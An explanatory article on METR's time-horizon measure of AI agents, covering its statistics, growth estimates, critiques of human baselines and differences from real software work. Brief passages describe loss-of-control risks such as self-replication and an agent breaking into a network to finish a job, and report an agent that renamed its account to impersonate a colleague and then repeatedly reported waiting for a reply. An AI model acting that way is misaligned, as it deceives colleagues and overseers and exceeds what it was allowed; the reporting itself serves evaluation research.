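# AI Agents on Long Tasks: Dangerous Capabilities and the Gap Between Tests and Real Software Work

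## What does it mean that an AI can do a two-hour task?

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take many actions towards a goal. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent repairing a program can open the files, change a line, run the program, read the error message and try again until it submits a result or uses up its budget. Over the past few years, agents have completed longer and longer computer tasks this way. Researchers usually measure the length of these tasks in human working time, so a "two-hour task" is one that takes a skilled person about two hours, regardless of how long the agent takes.

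The measure behind the phrase comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it receives access to models from these companies while also judging their products. It introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The paper's abstract raises two questions that the measure cannot settle by itself. The first is whether agents that do well on METR's tasks also do well at real software work. This is a question of external validity, the degree to which a test result holds outside the test. The second is what greater autonomy means for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025)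 lists work on both questions among the organisation's aims.

Autonomy here means the ability to complete a task without human help. It comes in degrees and doesn't imply free will or a wish for independence. In METR's tests, an agent receives written instructions, at most a few paragraphs long, and any files the job needs. Nobody answers its questions or points out its mistakes while it works. In the simplest set-up that Kwa and colleagues used, the model writes one command, a surrounding program (the "scaffold") executes it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a usage limit. An agent's success depends a lot on how it responds to its own mistakes. In one debugging run, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet put new code in the wrong place, hit a series of errors while trying to move it, and finally rewrote the whole file.

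A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable very large harm, whether a person or the AI itself directs it. Kwa and colleagues mention two: developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and self-replication outside human control. These examples illustrate two different problems, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool, such as a group that has an agent do the weapons work its members cannot. Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop or correct it, which can happen even if no user means harm. The same skill can lead to either problem. An agent that can break into a computer network might do so on a criminal's orders, or because the break-in helps it finish a job that its operators wanted done by other means. Keeping criminals away from the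 agent would help only in the first case.

### From timed people to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and these take people anywhere from a minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven research-engineering problems in machine learning, each set at eight hours. The other 66, which the team wrote for the purpose and named SWAA (software atomic actions), are single steps of 1 to 30 seconds. They exist because the oldest models in the comparison, such as GPT-2 from 2019, could do nothing longer. Some examples from the paper:

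| Time for a skilled person | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script (a file of commands) from run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from example files |
| 8 hours | Write custom code for graphics chips to make a trade-testing tool about 30 times faster without losing any of its functions |

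People attempt the tasks first. For the longer ones, METR hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, gave them the same working environment as the agents, timed them, and paid bonuses for success and speed. The paper draws on more than 800 of these timed attempts, or human baselines, which took 2,529 hours in all. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a single very slow attempt less weight than the ordinary average does. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the length themselves. On RE-Bench, people instead had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could, and an agent passes if it matches the average score of those who worked for about that long.

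The calculation excludes failed human attempts. On HCAST and RE-Bench together, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues left out the failures partly because people often failed for reasons that do not apply to a model. Some lacked the expertise for the task, and others gave up early because the pay scheme made it worthwhile to move on. They acknowledge that leaving out failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, and so understates what agents can do. When they applied their agent method to the human baseliners, it gave a horizon of about an hour and a half, although METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider that figure artificially low, but it is still a good reason not to read "two-hour horizon" as "equal to a professional who has two hours".

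The same model with the same instructions may succeed on one run and fail on the next, so Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task. Code in the test environment scores every run automatically, using a threshold to convert scores on a sliding scale into a pass or a fail. METR has since enlarged the collection to about 230 tasks and now makes six runs per task. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the new collection in January, the results generally fell within the earlier margins of error.

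The last step turns this mass of passes and fails into one number per agent. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR describes the decline with an S-shaped curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the predicted probability that the agent succeeds, and t is how long the task takes a human. The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The slope β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, and σ(0) is one half. METR chooses the h and β that best fit each agent's observed results. It gives groups of similar tasks less weight so that twenty variants of one puzzle do not dominate the fit.

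A time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which the fitted curve gives an agent a specified chance of success. That chance is 50% unless otherwise stated.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. These are realistic values. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, relayed METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. (They are no longer the state of the art. In November 2026 the abilities of public models that matter for AI research were still improving rapidly, and becoming harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.)

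The arithmetic is easier with odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In those terms, with natural logarithms, the formula becomes

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

An 80% chance of success is odds of 4 to 1. At 24 minutes, therefore, 4 = (120/24)^β = 5^β, which gives β = ln 4 / ln 5, or about 0.86. With h and β in hand, the curve yields a prediction for any length of task:

- On a 10-minute task the odds are 12^0.86, about 8.5 to 1, so predicted success is about 90%.
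- On the 56-minute script in the table it is about 66%.
- On an 8-hour task the odds are (1/4)^0.86, about 0.3 to 1, and predicted success is about 23%.

Each doubling of a task's length multiplies the agent's odds of success by about 0.55, so success declines gradually, with no sharp drop at two hours. The agent fails one in ten tasks that take a person ten minutes, and it finishes nearly a quarter of those that take a full working day. This slope is similar to those Kwa and colleagues found. Across the models they tested, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to values of β between roughly 0.8 and 1.

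The slope depends on the base of the logarithm, which matters when comparing these values with METR's own. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write METR's curve with base-2 logarithms, which would make the slope in the example about 0.6. The choice of base does not change the horizons.

Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian also tested the curve's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a human needs to do it. They re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. The assumption held up fairly well over most of the range, but difficulty hardly rose at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller achievement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 90% figure for a ten-minute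 task falls in that flat stretch, where the simple curve is least reliable.

### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

It means that the agent can do a task that would take a person two hours. The horizon measures a task's difficulty in human time, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which carries the organisation's current estimates, reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They look fewer things up, and they often write in one go what a person would build in stages. Running unattended all night therefore does not show that an agent has an eight-hour horizon. Volume does not make a task long either. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up and finish in an hour. Its typical long task is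 the repair of a complicated system in which each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

A two-hour horizon also does not cover everything a person could do at a desk in two hours. The original tasks all involved software engineering or research, so METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other fields. Horizons differ greatly between fields. In a January note by one of the original paper's main authors, METR (2026) reports similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer work that depends on seeing the screen. An agent with a two-hour software horizon would therefore have a visual horizon of one to three minutes. Such gaps may have narrowed since, but a horizon still means little unless the field is named. Even within software, the two hours are how long the task would take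 a newcomer to the project, such as a freelancer, rather than someone who knows it, and the test tasks are tidier than most real work.

An agent's 50% success rate on two-hour tasks is mostly an average over tasks that it can do and tasks that it cannot, and the time a task takes a person only partly explains the difference. METR's figures for GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, show this pattern. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task were a fair coin toss, an agent would pass all eight of its runs on only about one task in 256. Eight runs are too few to show that an agent will always succeed at a task, since one with a true success rate of 90% would still pass all eight about 43% of the time, but the broad pattern is clear enough.

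If each attempt at a two-hour task had an independent 50% chance of success, a user who ran the agent five times could expect at least one success in 31 cases out of 32. However, repeating GPT-5's attempts helps on the third of tasks where it sometimes succeeded, but not on the third where it always failed. The user also has to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy when a test program checks the work and can be hard when none exists.

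For the same reason, a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can be trusted with every job shorter than two hours. METR notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because errors are damaging or hard to spot. If the curve in the worked example held that far out, the agent would reach 98% only on tasks of about 80 seconds or less. That figure is only an illustration. In a March note on its statistical choices, METR (2026) points out that models occasionally fail even very easy tasks, which the logistic curve treats as near-certain successes, and that these failures can distort the whole fit. By the January note's estimate, measuring performance directly at 99% would take around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones, but METR's entire collection has about 230.

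## How fast are task lengths growing, and how sure are the figures?

GPT-2 had a time horizon of about a second in 2019. GPT-4 reached about four minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour in early 2025. Kwa and colleagues plotted the leading models of those years on a scale where each step up is a doubling, and the points fell close to a straight line. They estimated from its slope that the best models' horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, between 2019 and 2025, with a margin of error from 166 to 240 days. At that pace, horizons grow about 3.4-fold a year.

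Growth has been faster since then. METR kept adding models through 2025, and in January 2026 it also changed the task collection, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives doubling times for the old and new collections. The last column below is calculated from those doubling times.

| Task collection | Models released | Doubling time (margin of error) | Growth in a year |
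|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 170 tasks | since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 3.6-fold |
| Original, 170 tasks | since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6-fold |
| Original, 170 tasks | since 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| January 2026, 228 tasks | since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 7-fold |
| January 2026, 228 tasks | since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Both collections of tasks show growth speeding up, and the estimated doubling time depends more on the starting year than on the collection used. Over the whole period, both give a doubling time of 196 days, but only because METR reused the old collection's estimates for models from before 2023. The two collections' figures since 2024 are based on few models, and METR gives no margin of error for either one.

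The new tasks made the recent trend steeper by lowering the estimates for some older models and raising them for some newer ones. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 11%. The estimate for GPT-5, the model in the worked example above, rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, though the model itself had not changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so that the two collections measure slightly different trends.

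On 20 November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. This is between the two January figures. It also agrees with the January note by one of the original paper's main authors, in which METR put growth at about sixfold over the nine months after the paper, or one doubling every three and a half months. The tasks changed again between the 89-day and 110-day estimates, so the difference doesn't show that growth slowed.

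The November update also gives public models horizons of up to 27 hours. This figure comes from a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and it is not the next point on the January graph. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended work, where models did worse. News coverage has confused some of these numbers. Newsroom America gives the original graph a doubling time of four months, but that graph showed seven. Some reports call the 27 hours a "work week", which would normally mean about 40 hours.

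### Running out of long tasks

METR needed new tasks because few of the old ones were still hard for the best models. The January collection has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR has timed people on only five of these, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. No task is longer than 30 hours.

Measuring the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time requires tasks that it usually fails, and few remained by February 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counted 19 software-engineering tasks in the collection with estimated lengths above eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it comes from extending the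 fitted curve beyond the data. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this collection.

Small decisions by the analyst start to matter near the edge of the data. In its March note on those decisions, METR took the results for Opus 4.6 and changed the model's few failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes. This hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon came out at 9 hours instead of 12. This happened because the fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a few failures on trivial tasks make the whole curve slope more gently and reach 50% later. Without those failures, the curve could drop more steeply, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

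Without the publicly available tasks, which make up about 15% of the collection, Opus 4.6's time horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons change by only 5 to 10%. Much of the difference came from four machine-learning problems in RE-Bench. Opus 4.5 had succeeded on these between 0% and 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR's author suspects that the gain is real, because the model does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere, and that the result mostly shows how much a few tasks can change the headline figure.

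Task lengths are themselves uncertain. By the note's analysis, 80% of single timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. These errors do not cancel out among the longest tasks, because long tasks are rarer. A task listed at 20 hours is more likely to be an overestimated 10-hour task than an underestimated 40-hour one. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but the author could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. Capping every task at eight hours lowered the horizons by 10 to 15%.

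Most of the reasonable alternatives in the note lower recent 50% horizons, and few raise them. The results generally stay within the published margins of error because those margins are so wide. Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure also mistakenly included a term that flattened the curves. Removing it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

### Why the slope is firmer, and where it isn't

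An error that affects every task equally has no effect on the doubling time. If T is the doubling time and d the date, steady growth means

log₂ h = a + d/T

Multiplying every horizon h by the same constant changes a but not T, so the line on the graph moves up or down without changing slope. This shifts the date at which models reach a given level. A tenfold error equals 3.3 doublings, which is just under two years at the old doubling time of 207 days and one year at 3.6 months.

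*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post of 29 November (ErnestScribbler, 2026), tested how much uncertainty in human task times affects METR's results. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known. The reanalysis carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results, including failed attempts and tasks that nobody had finished. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be from about 5 to 28 hours. At the current pace, that shift equals just over four months of growth.

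Errors that grow with task length are more serious because they change the slope of the trend. METR argues in its January note that even these errors would not change the doubling time much, because the longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest. This is a good defence of the trend since 2019, but a weaker one of the recent acceleration, which depends on a much narrower range of task lengths. Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR quoted in the note, warns that most of the longer tasks have no timed attempts, so a consistent error in estimating how long they take could distort how much progress sped up in 2025.

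By a rough calculation, only a large error in METR's task lengths would remove the recent acceleration. Between early 2025 and February 2026, the leading horizon rose from about 1 hour to about 12, which is 3.6 doublings in a year, or one every 3.3 months. If the one-hour figure is right but noisy task lengths made the 12-hour figure too high, and it should be 30% lower, at 8.4 hours, the doubling time changes little, to 3.9 months. If it should be 3 hours, the doubling time becomes 7.6 months and the acceleration disappears. A fourfold overestimate across the long tasks seems unlikely, since individual estimates are usually within a factor of four and their errors partly cancel. But because only five of the 31 tasks were timed, nobody can rule it out from the January data alone.

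Part of the steep climb after 2023 was probably easier than it looks, because leading models were crossing the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. They crossed it in the period from GPT-4 in 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. On all 12 of their measures, curves that allow for the flat stretch predicted results on tasks held back from the fitting better than the simple curve did. Much of the improvement was for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for those models fell outside METR's margins of error.

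They also scored each model's general ability from the tasks it solved, without converting the score back into human time. After rescaling, these scores almost matched METR's published horizons, and did so more closely than their own corrected horizons. The graph may therefore be a good record of how fast models are improving, even where its figures in hours are wrong. The pattern may not continue, though, because, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, difficulty could rise more steeply or more gently with the time tasks take humans once researchers add longer tasks.

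Even an accurate measure of past growth leaves future growth uncertain. The reanalysis *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to the January data. All four matched the existing results about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. METR's original paper found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date, but that comparison ended with models from March 2025. There is a reasonable argument that growth must eventually become faster than exponential, because an AI able to do anything a person can would have no upper limit on its horizon, but how much faster is almost pure guesswork. METR's January note gives the example of a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. Changing only the number that sets how much easier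 each successive doubling gets moves the model's forecast for the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

### The people behind the human times

Every horizon depends on how long METR's baseliners took, and critics have questioned whether METR chose the right people. *Against the METR graph*, Witkin's article in the AI publication Transformer, concludes that nothing meaningful can come of comparing AI agents with them. For HCAST, the collection that supplied most of the longer tasks, METR recruited 140 people, mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and they made 563 attempts. Excluding failed attempts leaves around three completion times per task, often from the same few people.

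Witkin also objects to how METR paid the people it timed, which was $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. Hourly pay rewards slowness, and only the fastest person on a task earned the speed bonus. This is a fair worry, but another bonus weakens it. Everyone who succeeded also got half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time on that task. For example, on a task that averages four hours, someone on $80 an hour with no chance of being fastest earns $480 by finishing in four hours, or $120 an hour. Taking six hours earns $640, or about $107 an hour. Working slowly makes sense only for someone with nothing else to move on to, and Kwa and colleagues found that some people abandoned tasks early to start new ones. The scheme may have pushed some times up, but it is unlikely to have done so by a large factor.

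The complaint about expertise has much better evidence behind it, from METR itself. When METR had baseliners work on problems from its internal code, the people who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times faster. In recordings of 50 attempts, baseliners spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information. If maintainers were that much faster on everything, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2 hours 24 minutes of a maintainer's time. A 12-hour horizon therefore may not mean that an agent can replace an experienced employee for a day and a half.

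METR did not comment on the article before publication, but it concedes most of this point elsewhere. On its page of current estimates, it says the human times likely overestimate what an expert would need, because professionals know their own projects. It adds in the January note that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the baseliners. In its defence, METR argues that the paper's main result was the slope and the forecast drawn from it, and that using a consistent standard mattered more than the exact standard.

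Witkin replies that the errors are not the same for all tasks. There is a limit to how quickly anyone can do a very short task, but expertise might shorten long ones a great deal, in which case horizons have grown more slowly than the graph shows. This is one of the few objections that could change the doubling time, but some of the evidence points the other way. In the same recordings, baseliners on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That overhead inflates short tasks the most, so removing it would make growth look faster. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger people may have taken on the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look too short and growth too slow. Only METR's unpublished data could test this.

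Witkin argued that proper margins of error on the human times would be enormous, and that METR's published intervals leave them out. When ErnestScribbler included this uncertainty, the intervals for the horizons widened by 14%. That does not cover a bias shared by all the baseliners, which the factor of 2.3 is meant to address. Witkin also found that about a third of the HCAST task families he could check have public solutions, which models may have memorised. METR's test without the public tasks suggests that this matters little for most models, though Opus 4.6 is an exception.

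METR leaves out failed human attempts when estimating how long tasks take, though someone who gives up after six hours provides some evidence that the task takes longer than that. Including these attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47% in ErnestScribbler's analysis, which is evidence against the complaint that the human times are too long. The same failures explain why METR's professional baseliners have a horizon of about an hour and a half themselves. Taken literally, that figure would mean that agents overtook them during 2025.

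That figure is artificially low, but it illustrates a problem with measuring agents at a fixed 50% success rate. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so a fixed rate becomes a stricter standard relative to human performance. The post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares agents with human performance instead and argues that METR's method probably understates progress for this reason. Its author accepts that the resulting horizons depend heavily on which people set the standard, but using a stronger group moved the estimated date of human-level performance only from early to late 2026.

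### Forecasts and what happened

Cotra, who has since joined METR, published a forecast on 14 January 2026. Opus 4.5 then had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours, and extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Allowing for some recent acceleration, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance each of less than about 15 hours and more than about 40. Seven weeks later, with Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, the forecast already looked far too low. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would be more than 100 hours by the end of December.

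The January median forecast was close to the 27 hours in METR's November update, and the March revision was far too high. The comparison isn't quite fair, because both forecasts were about the kind of task in the January collection, and the 27 hours come from harder tasks. A model might well have a longer horizon on the old kind, but METR can no longer measure the best models on it. Cotra had foreseen this problem, doubting that METR's evaluators could build enough similar tasks to keep up through the year. Horizons also depend on how precisely a task is specified. In March, Cotra thought that agents already had horizons above 100 hours on very precisely specified projects, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run).

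The original paper's forecast now looks too slow. Kwa and colleagues extended the long-run trend and expected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, around 2030. A horizon of 27 hours is 2.6 doublings short of that. Models would reach 167 hours in the spring of 2028 if the horizon doubles every 207 days, the old pace, or around September 2027 if it doubles every 3.6 months. Both dates assume that the 27-hour figure belongs on the same scale.

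As time horizons lengthen, it may become unclear what they mean. A one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to share out, because each step depends on the one before. Cotra points out that a month of software work is usually a collection of smaller jobs, which several people could do at once. An agent that can reliably manage two-week pieces might therefore make progress on projects of any size, if other agents can divide the work well enough. That could be hard, since splitting up a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring how long a task would take a large team rather than one person. A more basic difficulty, raised in METR's January note, is that people on long projects consult their managers and colleagues, while METR's tasks at that time included no exchanges with a human.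 Results on those tasks therefore cannot show whether an agent with a three-year horizon could replace an employee who gets regular feedback, or one who gets none.

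## How do the test tasks differ from real software work?

In an appendix on the limits of their tasks, Kwa and colleagues list five differences from real work, one of which is having nobody to consult. They warn that the trend they found might not carry over to real work because of these differences. A sixth difference is context, the knowledge of a project that experienced staff have but the task description does not give.

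### What the tasks leave out

METR uses code to score every result in its collection, so someone has to fix the form of the answer and the definition of success in advance, which leaves less room for judgement. If a shop asks for a faster search page, a test can measure the loading time, but somebody has to decide whether it is acceptable for the page to sometimes show yesterday's prices, and whether the next programmer will be able to follow the code. According to METR's *Notes*, a page of informal research updates, maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' changes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of repairs to open-source programs.

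Automatic scoring also makes a task easy to train on. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. METR points out in its January note that companies can train on anything code can grade, and that they do so extensively. To avoid overstating the models' abilities, an automatically graded test would have to be more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, which is hard to achieve. Newsroom America reports that when METR had models design new AI evaluations for its November update, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

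METR's tasks involve no other people or programs that act on their own. In real work, a programmer who changes how an app stores addresses may have to ask the billing team which fields it uses and agree on a date for the switch. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated software company that failed at the simpler task of asking a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

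Few of the tasks require an agent to ration a limited resource. An engineer looking for a fault in a live payment system might be allowed only two restarts a night, and so has to learn as much as possible from each one. Two tasks in METR's collection are a little like this, because the agent has to guess a hidden function and test its behaviour sparingly. Both were among the hardest for models relative to their length.

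Few test tasks penalize a single mistake, either. An agent that breaks a file can usually repair it and still pass, whereas a programmer who runs a faulty clean-up command on a customer database may lose the data permanently. In the simulated company, resetting the agent to an earlier point would not have changed the account's name back. METR avoided tasks that penalize single mistakes partly to save money on human baselines, since it would still have to pay a person who made a mistake late in such a task but would get no usable completion time.

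The test environment also changes only when the agent changes it. On a real project, colleagues edit the same files, an outside service changes its data format, and the number of visitors rises during a test. When the system slows down, the engineer has to work out whether their latest change caused it.

Kwa and colleagues illustrate the role of context with the example of a maintainer fixing a bug. The maintainer is a high-context worker, who can guess the cause from earlier bugs, knows where in the code to look, and knows the organisation's priorities well enough to choose between a quick patch and a thorough repair. An equally skilled freelancer who opens the project for the first time is a low-context worker. METR's human times come from low-context workers, and it designed its tasks to need little context.

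Agents might learn to acquire context for themselves. Kwa and colleagues chose one month as their forecast target partly because new employees take about that long to settle in and start producing value. An agent with a one-month horizon could plausibly pick up context in the same way, but none of the study's tasks was long enough to test this.

### Are messier tasks harder for agents?

Kwa and colleagues checked in three ways whether their results hold for more realistic work. For one check, they turned the missing features into 16 "messiness factors" and gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task a point for every factor it had. Two contractors and a researcher labelled the tasks. The table groups the factors by subject.

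| Subject | Messiness factors |
|---|---|
| Judging success | Scoring is not wholly automatic; the scoring rules are partly hidden; the result must meet unstated needs to be useful; the agent has no ready way to check its answer |
| Cost of mistakes | A resource can run out for good; the starting state is hard to restore; an early mistake can permanently lower the score; an opponent exploits weak play |
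| Surroundings | The environment changes by itself; the agent's own effects are hard to tell from other causes; several things need coordinating in real time |
| Novelty and realism | The agent must gather information it could not already know; the situation is unusual; the task comes from real life and nobody has simplified it |
| The agent itself | The agent must modify itself or build itself a tool; it must lastingly improve its own general abilities |

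The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, higher than any of their tasks.

Among tasks of similar length, each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by roughly 8 percentage points. At that rate, an agent's success rate would be nearly 40 percentage points lower on a task scoring 8 than on a task of average messiness that takes people just as long. This is only a rough guide, because messiness accounts for about a quarter of the variation that length leaves unexplained. It may also exaggerate the effect, because the researchers chose factors they expected to trouble the models of the time, and later models may have different weaknesses.

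One small experiment shows how hard it is to predict what will trouble an agent. One HCAST task is to find a fact in "the AR report", which is somewhere in a set of folders. The researchers made a messier version by giving the files and folders meaningless names and no longer saying which report to look in. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but OpenAI's o1 succeeded in 50% of its runs, up from 34%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the file used the name "ARA report", and guessed. When it wasn't given the report's name, it searched more widely.

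Kwa and colleagues then compared progress on the messier and tidier halves of the tasks. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. Success rates on the messier half were lower throughout but showed no sign of levelling off.

### Real repairs, estimated times

Another check applied METR's method to SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are real repairs to large open-source projects such as Django, a toolkit for building websites. Its builders kept only clearly described repairs that code could check, so it provides little evidence about messiness. The horizon on these tasks doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days on METR's own tasks for models released in 2024.

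The difference probably comes from the time estimates. Annotators for SWE-bench Verified estimated, without timing anyone, how long each repair would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code, and sorted the repairs into four ranges. Kwa and colleagues converted each range into a single number, the geometric mean of its two ends, so "under 15 minutes" became 3.9 minutes. When METR's contractors tried four repairs from that range, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 33. Two repairs in the range of one to four hours took between two and three hours each, about as long as the annotators expected.

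If the easy repairs take a newcomer eight times as long as the estimate, weak models look worse than they are, because they can do only easy repairs. Strong models' horizons depend more on the longer repairs, where the estimates are better. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds and o1 had one of 51 minutes. On METR's tasks, their horizons were 6.4 minutes and 39 minutes. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon therefore doubled almost six times on SWE-bench Verified, but only 2.6 times on METR's tasks.

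This check covers six models and tests the estimates with seven timed attempts. It is evidence of exponential growth on real, well-specified repairs, but the 70-day figure is no reason to think progress is faster on real work than on METR's tasks.

### Six jobs from METR's own code

METR also tested agents on five problems that its staff had to fix in one of its own code repositories. One problem contained two unrelated jobs, so the researchers split it. They ran three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1), usually five or more times on each job. Nobody had filtered the problems to make them easy to check by code. Maintainers scored each result by hand, as they would a pull request (a proposed change submitted for review). A change they could merge as is got 1, one with only minor quibbles got 0.75, one that needed small corrections first got 0.25, and one that needed a fundamental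 rewrite got 0.

| Job | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Best model's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a missing-file error | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 0.88 |
| Correct the weighting in a statistical routine | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0 |
| Problem 9, first part | 235 minutes | no time given | 0 |
| Problem 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1 |
| Problem 10 | 20 minutes | no time given | 0 |
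| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.02 |

The finding that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers comes from only four jobs, and on one of them the contractor had a slightly different version. The smallest gap, on the statistical routine, is an underestimate because that contractor's change scored only 0.25, and a finished one would have taken more than 113 minutes.

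The agents did about as well as METR's curve predicts from the contractors' times, but worse than it predicts from the maintainers' times. Adding the comments took a maintainer five minutes, so it should have been easy for the agents, but none succeeded in about 30 runs. This comparison is the best direct evidence for reading a time horizon as the time a task takes someone with little knowledge of the project.

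Agents and contractors struggled with different things, though. Contractors often didn't know the tools and asked questions like "what is DVC?" (a program that tracks data files). The agents knew the tools but struggled with the wider code around the job. More general knowledge would have helped the contractors but would not have solved the agents' problem.

Maintainers also spent an average of 3.5 minutes reviewing each attempt, although easy jobs took less. At that average, an agent that needs two attempts at a five-minute job saves the maintainer no time, because reviewing both takes seven minutes.

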